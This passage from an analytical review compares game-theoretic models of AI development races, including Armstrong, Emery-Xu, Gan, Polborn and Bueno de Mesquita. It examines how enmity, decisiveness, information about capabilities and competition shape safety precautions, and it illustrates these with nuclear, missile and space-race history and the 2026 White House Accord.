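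The weights always add up to 1, so the loser's tests do not themselves add to the total danger. All of the extra risk comes from the weaker incentive to be careful. In reality, a second series of tests would plausibly add to the danger too, making the race worse than the extension implies.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a public-good effect, since each developer bears the burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. They compare it with air pollution. After 1985, countries reduced sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides, a difference the researchers attribute to each country keeping more of the benefit from its own sulphur cuts.

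When developers know only their own capability, the extension also changes who takes the most risk. If enmity is below 1, weak developers become more careful, because their precautions matter to them even if they lose. The most dangerous developers are then moderately strong ones, which are also more likely to win than weak ones. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that policymakers facing such a race should focus more on highly capable developers, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. When capabilities are public, they rely on simulations, at *m* = 5 and *m* = 10, and again find that risk rises as the loser's safety counts for more.

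### Fission research, 1939–42

Emery-Xu and colleagues see rising decisiveness in the early history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 44 tons to a pound. Nobody could tell how much a little extra effort would achieve, and scientists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union kept publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States greatly increased its spending and, by their account, gave safety a smaller share.

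Part of this fits Ord's history well. The 44-ton estimate appeared in a journal in May 1939. In February 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Britain, calculated that a pound or two might be enough. Because a bomb now seemed practical, they sent the British government a secret memorandum instead of publishing.

But fear of Germany was also growing. The physicist Leo Szilard had kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret since 1933, when nobody knew how to produce one, because he worried about its military uses. After news of fission spread in January 1939, he tried to persuade others to keep their work secret too. A French team refused and published in March and April. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret military project followed immediately. War began in September. Frisch later said he had worked on the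 bomb because Britain was at war and German scientists had probably had the same idea. In the model's terms, this fear is a reason to expect high enmity, and it grew over the same months as confidence in the bomb.

The change from openness to secrecy was also uneven. In 1940, American researchers published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and atomic scientists protested the publication. Bernstein, in *Secrets*, a review of a history of nuclear secrecy, notes that the details of plutonium's discovery that December stayed unpublished until after the war. German scientists published their own discovery of neptunium as late as 1942, three years after their government's secret project began.

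Administrative delay and the war also explain some of the increase in American spending. In July 1941 a British committee concluded in its MAUD report that a bomb was practical, but the head of the American programme filed the report away. The physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly from Britain to find out why the Americans had not responded. The United States entered the war in December 1941 and made its major commitment to the bomb in September 1942. It spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

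The uncertainty also remained. The MAUD report underestimated the cost of a uranium plant by a factor of more than 40. The American programme paid for several methods of separating uranium and two kinds of bomb at once, to improve the odds that something would work. The government seems to have been able to afford insurance against bad luck without knowing exactly what an extra unit of effort would achieve.

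Publishing results also differs from taking precautions. Szilard saw secrecy itself as a precaution, because it kept dangerous knowledge from Germany. The worry most like the model's disaster, that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, arose only in the summer of 1942. Ord reports that the scientists immediately began further calculations, but there is no earlier effort on that danger to compare with theirs. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than a chance of ending humanity, which implies an enmity below 1 even towards Nazi Germany. Emery-Xu and colleagues give no figures for the decline in safety's share of spending, and Ord's breakdown of the project's costs has no separate entry for safety.

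According to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on mistaken beliefs about arms races, Germany decided against its own Manhattan Project in 1942, before the American programme reached full speed. The Americans were therefore responding to their beliefs about a rival, as developers in a model respond to their beliefs about *m*. But feasibility, fear and money all increased at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case how much of the haste came from decisiveness.

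### Rapid progress as a sign of decisiveness

Because *m* is hard to measure, Emery-Xu and colleagues look for signs of what competitors believe about it. They suggest that a state probably believes *m* is high if it expects rapid progress or is certain about the key technical facts. They use this idea to interpret the atomic bomb case, and warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could make a race more dangerous. Their example is the media excitement over large language models, which they contrast with expert forecasts that human-level AI was decades away. AI has since advanced much faster than those forecasts implied, which weakens the example.

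The link between speed and *m* is a conjecture. The model has no rate of progress, and none of its propositions connects the two. Progress can be slow even when *m* is high. For example, a new generation of fighter jets may take many years to develop even though engineers know how to turn effort into performance. *m* can also be low when progress is fast, as when a sudden advance comes from a chance discovery and nobody can predict who will make it. *m* is closer to a measure of certainty about the route to a technology than a measure of speed.

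Even along a predictable route, the effect of faster progress depends on which differences between developers it magnifies. Two developers with μ = 0.5, η = 1 and *m* = 6 face a 56 percent risk of disaster when neither knows any capabilities. If faster progress doubles every difference in performance, including the advantage from cutting safety, the effect is the same as doubling *m*, and the risk rises to 68 percent. This might happen if precautions take a fixed number of weeks and each week now brings twice as much progress. If faster progress instead doubles the differences in capability but leaves the performance lost to precautions unchanged, cutting safety is less likely to close the gap, and the risk falls to 35 percent. The conjecture is therefore more plausible where safety work, such as long periods of testing, takes calendar time that developers cannot shorten.

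Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that all competitors know *m* and agree on it. They leave the case where beliefs differ for future work, but suggest that a state that believes *m* is low might still cut safety because it thinks its rival believes *m* is high.

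## Knowing how capable rivals are

A developer's beliefs about its rivals' strength also affect how much safety it gives up. The formula *s* = μ/(*en*) applies to teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues also solved their model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). To their surprise, the race was safest when teams knew nobody's capability.

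### When each team knows only its own capability

Suppose two teams each know their own capability but only the range from which their rival's is drawn. More capable teams then take more safety precautions. If both teams took full precautions, a team near the bottom of the range would almost never win, so it would lose almost nothing by cutting safety. A team near the top would probably win anyway, and cutting safety would make that likely victory more dangerous.

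In equilibrium, more capable teams always score higher, so a team with capability *x* wins with probability *x*/μ. Its expected loss from lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε is therefore ε × *x*/μ.

The gain depends on how many possible rivals the cut overtakes. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on precautions, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do. Suppose each extra unit of capability adds 1/(*e* + 1) units of safety. It then adds only *e*/(*e* + 1) units to the score, and a cut of ε overtakes any rival whose capability is up to ε(*e* + 1)/*e* higher. The chance that the rival falls in that band is ε(*e* + 1)/(*e*μ). Beating such a rival is worth *se*, as before, so the expected gain is ε × *s*(*e* + 1)/μ. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = *x*/(*e* + 1), which confirms the assumed slope. For *n* teams the result is

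*s*(*x*) = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1),

up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams, μ = 0.5 and *e* = 1, the weakest possible team takes no precautions and the strongest possible team takes a quarter of full precautions. The more capable team has an average capability of 0.33, so the winner's safety averages 0.17 and the risk of disaster is 83 percent.

Reducing enmity helps much less when teams know their own capability than when they know nothing. At *e* = 0.25, teams that know nothing take full precautions, but teams that know their own capability still face a 73 percent risk. Friendlier teams lose less by being beaten, but strong ones also give up more of their advantage for safety, which brings the scores closer together. A team can then overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. The band of capability across which it overtakes them is twice as wide as the cut at *e* = 1 and five times as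 wide at *e* = 0.25.

### When capabilities are public

If everyone knows everyone's capability and luck plays no part, safety depends only on enmity and on the leader's lead over the runner-up, Δ (delta). Suppose the lead is 0.3, enmity is 1 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, where 1 is full precaution. The follower can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.2. That gives it almost a 20 percent chance of a safe victory, while losing gives it nothing. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety to 0.3. The follower could then win only by taking no precautions at all, which would leave it no chance of a safe victory.

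In general, a follower that overtakes a leader with safety *s* can have a safety level of at most *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower stays behind if *s* − Δ is no more than *s*(1 − *e*), which means that *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or full precaution if its lead is at least *e*.

Close races are now the most dangerous, even if both teams are strong. The following examples use *e* = 1 and μ = 0.5.

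| Capabilities of the two teams | Winner's safety, private information | Winner's safety, public information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 and 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

Publishing capabilities makes the race between two strong teams much more dangerous and the one-sided race much safer. Whether publication is a good idea overall depends on how often each kind of race occurs.

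### Comparing the risks

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have gives the overall risk of disaster.

| μ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A team that knows nothing expects to win half the time, so it always has something to lose by cutting safety. Learning its own capability makes a weak team less careful, and even the strongest possible team takes no more precaution than it would if it knew nothing. Public information makes some leaders more careful, but the average lead is only a third of μ, which is too small to offset the lower safety in close races.

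Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information. Their result covers information about capabilities, but not information about the stakes, such as a warning that the technology is dangerous.

Public information can be safer or riskier than private information, depending on enmity (*e*) and μ. The two risks are equal when *e* = 1 and μ is 1 or less. Otherwise, lower enmity favours public information and a larger μ favours private. The 2013 risk formulas imply that public information becomes riskier than private once μ exceeds 1 at *e* = 1, 1.44 at *e* = 0.9, 1.67 at *e* = 0.5 and 2.17 at *e* = 0.25. For enmity up to about 0.62, the threshold is ((*e* + 1)² + *e*²)/(3*e*).

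Increasing μ, the range of capabilities, reduces risk more with private information than with public information. With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both are weak is proportional to 1/μ². With public information, the risk comes from teams that are close in capability, and the chance of that is proportional to 1/μ. At *e* = 1, increasing μ from 4 to 8 reduces the private risk from 8 to 2 percent, but the public risk only from 23 to 12 percent.

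Extra competitors can make a race safer when information is private. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent, but at μ = 5 it lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak. This matters little in practice because it happens only when the race is already fairly safe.

*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, explains the danger differently. When the higher score always wins, payoffs drop sharply between narrow victory and narrow defeat. Not knowing a rival's capability makes the drop more gradual, much as luck does. A commenter argued that real races mostly lack such sharp drops, because nobody is sure who will win and the runner-up can still do well, so extra information probably does little harm.

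The cliff explains why close rivals are so reckless when they can see each other's capabilities, but not why private information is riskier than public information in the two middle rows of the table, where the cliff is equally steep. In those rows, the larger problem is weak teams with little to lose. Publishing capabilities would show some of them that they are too far behind to bother trying.

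### How luck changes the comparison

Emery-Xu and colleagues repeat the comparison in a contest partly decided by luck. With μ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, they find that public information is riskier than private when decisiveness, *m*, is above about 6 and safer when it is below. Total ignorance is no riskier than private information at any value of *m*.

In the model, making capabilities public has two opposing effects. Some competitors discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover that they are close and cut safety drastically to get ahead. The balance depends on *m* because close rivals quickly become more cautious as luck matters more. Without luck, two equally capable developers that know they are equal take no precautions at all. At the same enmity of 0.9, their safety level is 0.11 at *m* = 20 and 0.37 at *m* = 6, and they take full precautions once *m* falls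 to about 2.2.

Private information makes the change slower. A developer that cannot see its rival's capability does not know whether the race is close, so a little more luck changes its calculation only slightly. Weak developers continue to gamble, and luck lets them win more often. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a race in which one developer's capability is fixed at the middle of the range and the other's varies. With public information, the danger peaks where the two are equal, but safety there recovers rapidly as *m* falls. With private information, the danger is greatest when the second developer is weak, and safety recovers much more slowly.

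High decisiveness alone does not make public information riskier than private. With μ = 0.5 and enmity at 0.5, public information is safer even in the 2013 model, which has no luck. The example with the switch at *m* = 6 lies almost exactly on the boundary between cases where public information is safer and cases where private information is. Without luck, the 2013 formulas give it a risk of 49.5 percent under both conditions, so the disadvantage of public information appears above *m* = 6 and then fades as luck disappears. The switching point is specific to that example.

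The revised result still changes the practical advice. In their forum summary, *information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is beneficial, at least in the early and uncertain stages of a technology. In the longer paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that private knowledge is safer in the final stages of a race or in a well-established field. A disclosure policy that was sensible at the beginning might therefore need to change later, and it would be hard to know when because *m* has not been measured.

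### Four historical cases

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with one historical case for each combination of private or public capabilities and a small or large gap. They assess how much risk the country behind the leader took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private capabilities | South Africa's nuclear weapons: low risk | Intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| Public capabilities | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

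In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet government hoped that the United States would consider itself too far behind to compete. But the Soviets did not back up the claim, so the Americans had to guess how many missiles they had. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40, and it learned that year that the Soviet Union had 4.

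This is a plausible example of a country hurrying because it thinks it is behind. It fits the model less well, because a developer in the model knows the correct range of its rival's capability even when it cannot see the capability itself. The Air Force's estimates were far too high, and CIA estimates at the time, though also too high, still put the United States ahead. The United States also built most of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after discovering that it was ahead. This buildup was closer to an ordinary arms race, in which countries accumulate weapons, than to the model's race for a new technology.

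In the space race, the gap between the rivals was small and the evidence was public. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, he reversed that decision, and an American satellite reached orbit in January 1958.

The launch clearly made the Americans hurry, but Emery-Xu and colleagues give no evidence that it made them take fewer precautions. The accident the paper mentions, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, happened in 1986. The paper also acknowledges that the space race was probably less risky than most technology races. A failed launch mainly hurts the country that attempts it, whereas a disaster in the model hurts everyone. The case is also not independent of the missile race. Khrushchev's boast and Sputnik came in the same month,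 and the rocket that carried Sputnik was a converted intercontinental missile. It therefore takes some judgement to say that American officials faced a large hidden gap in missiles and a small visible gap in satellites at the same time.

South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. It prioritised secrecy over speed, completed its first weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, but rivals did not know how far the programme had advanced, and no wider race followed.

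Secrecy may well have prevented a race in South Africa's case, though not in the way the model describes. Competitors with private information in the model know they are in a race but not how capable their rivals are, whereas South Africa's neighbours did not know there was much of a race to join. It is also hard to see why the gap counts as small when both superpowers already had large nuclear arsenals. In the model, a country that far behind with private information would be expected to gamble, but South Africa did not.

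The last case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries reveal their nuclear activities and receive help with peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that countries with little capability can see that racing would be futile. Even Argentina and Brazil, which have the technical ability to build a bomb, have chosen not to. North Korea is an exception, which they attribute to high enmity.

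But besides making capabilities visible, the treaty offers technology to countries that comply, and those that try to build a weapon risk international retaliation, as Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves point out. Either could discourage a weapons programme even if capabilities were secret. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a country that has already decided not to build a bomb loses little by admitting inspectors.

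Cases like these can show that the model's ideas apply to recognisable situations and that its mechanisms are possible, but not how common those mechanisms are. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case to fit each combination. None of the four includes a measure of precautions, the quantity the model predicts. A proper test would start from a list of technology races compiled without regard to how they turned out, and would compare something like the share of each budget that went to safety.

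### Why ignorance is not a policy

A regulator that tried to make the race safer by stopping developers from publishing their results could increase the risk, because secrecy hides a developer's capability only from its rivals. It turns public information into private information, which at μ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.25 would raise the risk from 42 to 73 percent. The risk would fall to zero only if developers also didn't know their own capability.

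Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat the no-information case as a lower limit on what competitors could know. A developer that knows its own capability very well may still be unsure of winning because of luck, but in the no-information case it does not even know whether its resources help it make progress. That might be true when a field is new, but it becomes less true with every experiment. Armstrong and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they consider splitting teams in the rare situations where more competitors would help, because the new teams would have to forget one another's capabilities.

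The benchmark suggests a reason for developers to commit to safety levels early. If they did so before learning how capable they were, they would face the same choice as ignorant teams. The commitment would have to be binding, since a developer that later discovered it was weak would want to abandon it.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share the information they already have when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can damage the trust that safety agreements require. Hostile competitors most need such agreements, but following this advice could make it harder for them to reach one.

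Secrecy can also leave competitors badly wrong about each other, a problem that neither model includes. Shortly before the missile scare, American officials made a similar mistake about Soviet bombers. In 1956 a reconnaissance flight counted the aircraft at one base, and analysts used the count to estimate the size of the whole Soviet fleet, but the whole fleet was at that base. The US Air Force responded by greatly expanding its own bomber force, which peaked at more than 2,500 aircraft.

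In the 2013 model, overestimating or underestimating a rival can raise the risk. In the earlier example, the leader is ahead by 0.3 at an enmity of 1, and accurate information leads to a 70 percent risk. If the leader overestimates its rival and thinks its lead is only 0.1, it lowers its safety level to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. If it underestimates the rival and thinks its lead is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. A follower that notices the mistake can then win with a safety level just below 0.2, for a risk of about 80 percent.

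Overestimates of Germany's progress seem to have helped hasten the atomic bomb programme. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to support research on a bomb, later said that he would have done nothing for it if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But better information might not have slowed the work. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

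AI developers today have a mixture of public and private information about each other, because they can test the models their rivals release but not those used only internally. Announcements alone would not reliably reveal internal progress, because a developer may exaggerate its progress to discourage competitors, as Khrushchev did, or conceal it to avoid provoking them. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal this progress before release. In their model, that also makes it easier for firms to sustain a slower pace.

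## How much of the haste comes from the prize

Even a developer with no rivals may hurry, because it wants the benefits of AI sooner and ignores the danger to everyone else. Gan calls this ignored danger the *hazard externality* and tries to separate its effect from that of competition for the prize. The distinction matters for policy because sharing the prize would weaken the competition, while making developers liable for harm to others would address the externality.

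### Three laboratories, one shared danger

In Gan's model, three equally capable laboratories go through a takeoff that starts when AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gives 5 percent of its computing power to safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever share they choose.

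The danger grows with capability and the speed of each advance, and shrinks as safety knowledge accumulates. That knowledge takes time to acquire, so a slower laboratory knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level with a dangerous system in use. In the main scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra exposure, so delay reduces risk.

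A disaster at any laboratory destroys what all three have at stake. If there is no disaster, each keeps a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth 3*B*. The winner then has 4*B* and each loser has *B*, so the enmity is 0.75. Each month of delay reduces these rewards by 0.25 percent.

The chance of winning the prize depends on the laboratories' arrival dates, through a logistic contest like the one in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how decisive a head start is. At Gan's main value for κ, 0.075 per month, a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins only 55 percent of the time.

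### When a laboratory accepts a month's delay

Suppose the three laboratories are level and one considers arriving a month later, which would lower its chance of winning from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Its expected stake is 2*B* (its own business, worth *B*, plus a one-in-three chance of 3*B*), so the lower chance costs it 2.5 percent of that stake. Waiting costs another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

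In return, the laboratory becomes less likely to cause a disaster. Let *V* be the hazard avoided if all three laboratories take a month longer, where hazard is the accumulated rate of disaster and, for small values, nearly equals its probability. Each laboratory creates a third of the danger, so one laboratory's delay avoids only *V*/3. The delay also protects the other two laboratories, but the laboratory that delays doesn't count their benefit. It accepts the delay only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so *V* must be at least 8.25 percent.

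For *N* laboratories and a monthly discount rate *r*, the condition is

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*,

where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake, or 0.5 in this example. Multiplying by *N* gives

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

If a common rule makes all the laboratories slow down together, nobody's odds of winning change, the industry avoids all of *V*, and the only downside is the wait. A month's delay is then worthwhile whenever *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.25 percent. Gan rounds the threshold under racing to 8.3 percent, which is 33 times as high.

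In the main scenario, the faster the laboratories go, the more hazard an extra month would avoid. Racing laboratories therefore speed up until *V* reaches 8.3 percent. At that point, if all three delayed by one more month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 73 percent, but none of them would choose to delay alone.

### Removing the prize or the externality

Gan calculates what the laboratories would do if the contest, the externality, or both disappeared. Gan removes the contest by awarding the prize through a lottery that ignores arrival dates, and the externality by making each laboratory count all the danger that its own research creates.

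| Forces at work | *V* needed to accept a month's delay | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

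Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent. Computing power grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is larger than a laboratory's entire initial stock. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best share would be 7.7 percent and the risk would be 47 percent.

The common rule is best for the laboratories. It more than triples each laboratory's expected stake, even after the long wait. It does not account for customers or the harm a catastrophe would do to the public.

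Halving κ, the decisiveness of the contest, lowers the racing risk from 75 to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the risk to 81 percent. Halving the prize's share of the stakes has the same effect as halving κ, because only their product appears in the condition. A modest prize can therefore cause as much haste as a large one if a small lead is more likely to secure it. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where firms choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology. If the contest is decisive enough, every firm drops all restrictions, even when winning is worth very little compared with avoiding disaster.

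### Why the prize's share is 91 or 39 percent

The common rule lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it by 63 points, from 75 to 12 percent, so the prize seems to explain 91 percent of the reduction. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it by another 27 points, which puts the prize's share at 39 percent. Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent.

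Both calculations are correct. They differ because the effects of the contest and the externality multiply. Starting from the common rule's 0.25 percent, the contest alone makes the hazard needed to justify a month's delay 11 times as large, the externality alone makes it 3 times as large, and the two together make it 33 times as large. Most of the danger appears only when both are present, so removing either one first eliminates much of it.

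The results of the two possible remedies are therefore more informative than the choice between 91 and 39 percent. In this scenario, ending the contest alone would reduce the risk to 12 percent, while making each laboratory bear the full harm it causes would reduce it to 33 percent. Ending the contest works better, though either remedy would prevent more than half of the risk.

That ranking depends on how dangerous the technology is. When Gan repeats the exercise with a racing risk of 25 percent, the prize's share falls to 69 percent if the contest is removed first and 20 percent if it is removed second, an average of 44 percent. Ending only the contest would then leave a risk of about 10 percent, while ending only the externality would leave about 8 percent.

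### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff are inputs to the model. Gan takes both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and says they describe a scenario and are not estimates.

Gan also assumes that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, and sets κ to produce that result. At that speed, a month's delay avoids 8.3 percent of hazard. Impatience and the externality together explain only 0.75 percent, so Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 percent to the contest. The prize matters less in the 25 percent scenario because a month's delay at the same racing speed avoids only 1.7 percent of hazard there, which leaves less for the contest to explain.

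Attributing the haste to the prize would be wrong if laboratories had other reasons to hurry, such as pressure from investors or a belief that the danger is small. The last reason could matter a great deal because, even without a contest, impatience and the externality lead the model's laboratories to put more than half of their computing power into research when the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe is 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff. A laboratory that shared them might race as hard as Gan's do without caring who wins.

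The model also measures speed rather than safety spending. Gan fixes the share of computing power for safety research because serving customers earns nothing in the model, so a laboratory that could choose the share would move all of its customers' computing power into safety. The results therefore do not show whether a larger prize would lead developers to spend less on safety, which is the trade-off in the 2013 model.

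Gan calculates that imposing an increase in the safety share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the racing risk only to 54 percent. Better safety makes a month's delay less valuable to the laboratories, so they respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Under a common rule, the same 25 percent share gives a risk of 4 percent.

A companion paper by Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines where extra computing power for safety should come from. Taking it from customers, and doing most of the extra safety work early, lowers a 75 percent risk to 51 percent and a 25 percent risk to 14 percent. That plan does not change when capabilities advance. In a race, some of its benefit might disappear as the laboratories sped up.

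### Slowing down alone

If only one laboratory adopted the pace set by the common rule, its rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The industry's risk would fall to 57 percent, a drop only 27 percent as large as the one the rule achieves when it binds every laboratory.

Rivals respond even less when one laboratory slows only slightly. They become more likely to win and so have more to lose from a disaster, which encourages them to slow down too. But their chances of winning also move closer to 50%, where a little extra speed changes them most, which encourages them to go faster. For three laboratories, these effects cancel out when the prize is worth exactly three times the business that every survivor keeps, as in Gan's main scenario. With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up.

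### The White House Accord

The distinction between safety and speed also shapes Gan's analysis of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation.

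The companies have since started putting it into practice. On December 3, their leaders and the chairs of the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four central goals, including hiring external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because every laboratory can still choose its research share and gains as much from speed as before. The audits could still lower the risk if they led to more or better safety work. If they made safety work 25 percent more productive and speed did not change, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent.

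The accord allows its commitments to be made law later. Gan points out that this would make the audits compulsory but still let each company set its own speed. A voluntary promise to slow down would not last, because each company would gain by breaking it.

These conclusions follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. The accord does not limit speed, and laboratories in the model change their speed only if the reward for speed or the danger of going faster changes. Gan does not assess how well the audits would work. The model also cannot show whether auditors might help rivals slow down together by revealing each laboratory's progress, because its laboratories choose their speed once and never observe each other.

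A common rule would raise a legal problem, because competitors that agree to limit their research may violate competition law. Gan notes that US guidance weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standards instead of banning them outright. Gan therefore suggests treating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output.

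### When firms divide resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide resources between speed and safety, a choice that Gan leaves out. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, which makes the resulting AI more dangerous.

They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it, yet the firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm outside the race would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

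An invented example shows that this is consistent. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a firm, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −150. If the winner's AI has an even chance of causing a catastrophe, winning has an expected value of −25, and the firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build an equally dangerous AI, staying out has an expected value of −75, so the firm is better off trying to win.

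The paper suggests that this helps explain why AI executives warn about catastrophe and call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every company could benefit theirs, but stopping alone would not. Executives may not reason this way, however, since a company might also support regulation to keep out smaller competitors.

The critical number also affects whether limits on computing power would improve safety. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can do more safety work while also moving faster, but they make it less safe when there are many. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI but could make a concentrated industry more dangerous.

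Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about the effect of one firm's restraint. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to spending more on safety leads its rivals to slow down, and all of them can benefit. A cautious government project can have a similar effect. The outcome in both their model and Gan's depends heavily on how much rivals respond, and neither model provides evidence of how real companies would respond.

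### Whether more competitors make the race worse

Extra competitors raise the risk in Gan's model too. Two racing laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into research and face a 53 percent risk. With three laboratories the risk is 75 percent. With four or five it is 81 percent, because they put all their computing power except the fixed safety share into research. Laboratories put more into research as their number grows because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the harm it causes.

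Part of this result comes from how Gan counts danger. In the main version, the total danger at a given speed is the same for any number of laboratories, so each laboratory's share shrinks as the number grows. In another version, each laboratory adds its own fixed amount of danger. The hazard needed to justify a month's delay then peaks with three laboratories and falls slightly with four or five. Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in every case Gan calculates, up to five, because a disaster can start in more places.

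A year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, Polborn concluded that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more makes each less reckless. In Polborn's model, every firm deploys its technology, and the least restricted one determines the danger. With more firms, a small increase in power is less likely to change who wins, but the loss from a disaster stays almost as large.

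Polborn's formula implies that the pressure on each firm is greatest with two competitors only when enmity is below 0.5. At the enmity of 0.75 that Gan uses, the pressure is greatest with three, as in Gan's second version. The two models differ less in how they treat the contest than in how much of the danger they assume each additional competitor creates or ignores.

Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can make a race safer when capabilities are private. This result depends on teams differing in strength, because extra teams then make a strong and careful winner more likely. It cannot occur in Gan's model, where all laboratories are equally strong. The finding is also a weak argument for having more AI companies today, because it assumes that only the winner's AI ever runs. Several companies already run advanced systems at the same time, and any of those systems might cause harm.

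Competition can also slow firms down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can make firms deploy AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar, but that firms may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting makes sense only if the firm expects to survive the rival's mistakes, so such delay is more likely when the risk is an ordinary failure than when it is a disaster like those in Gan's model.

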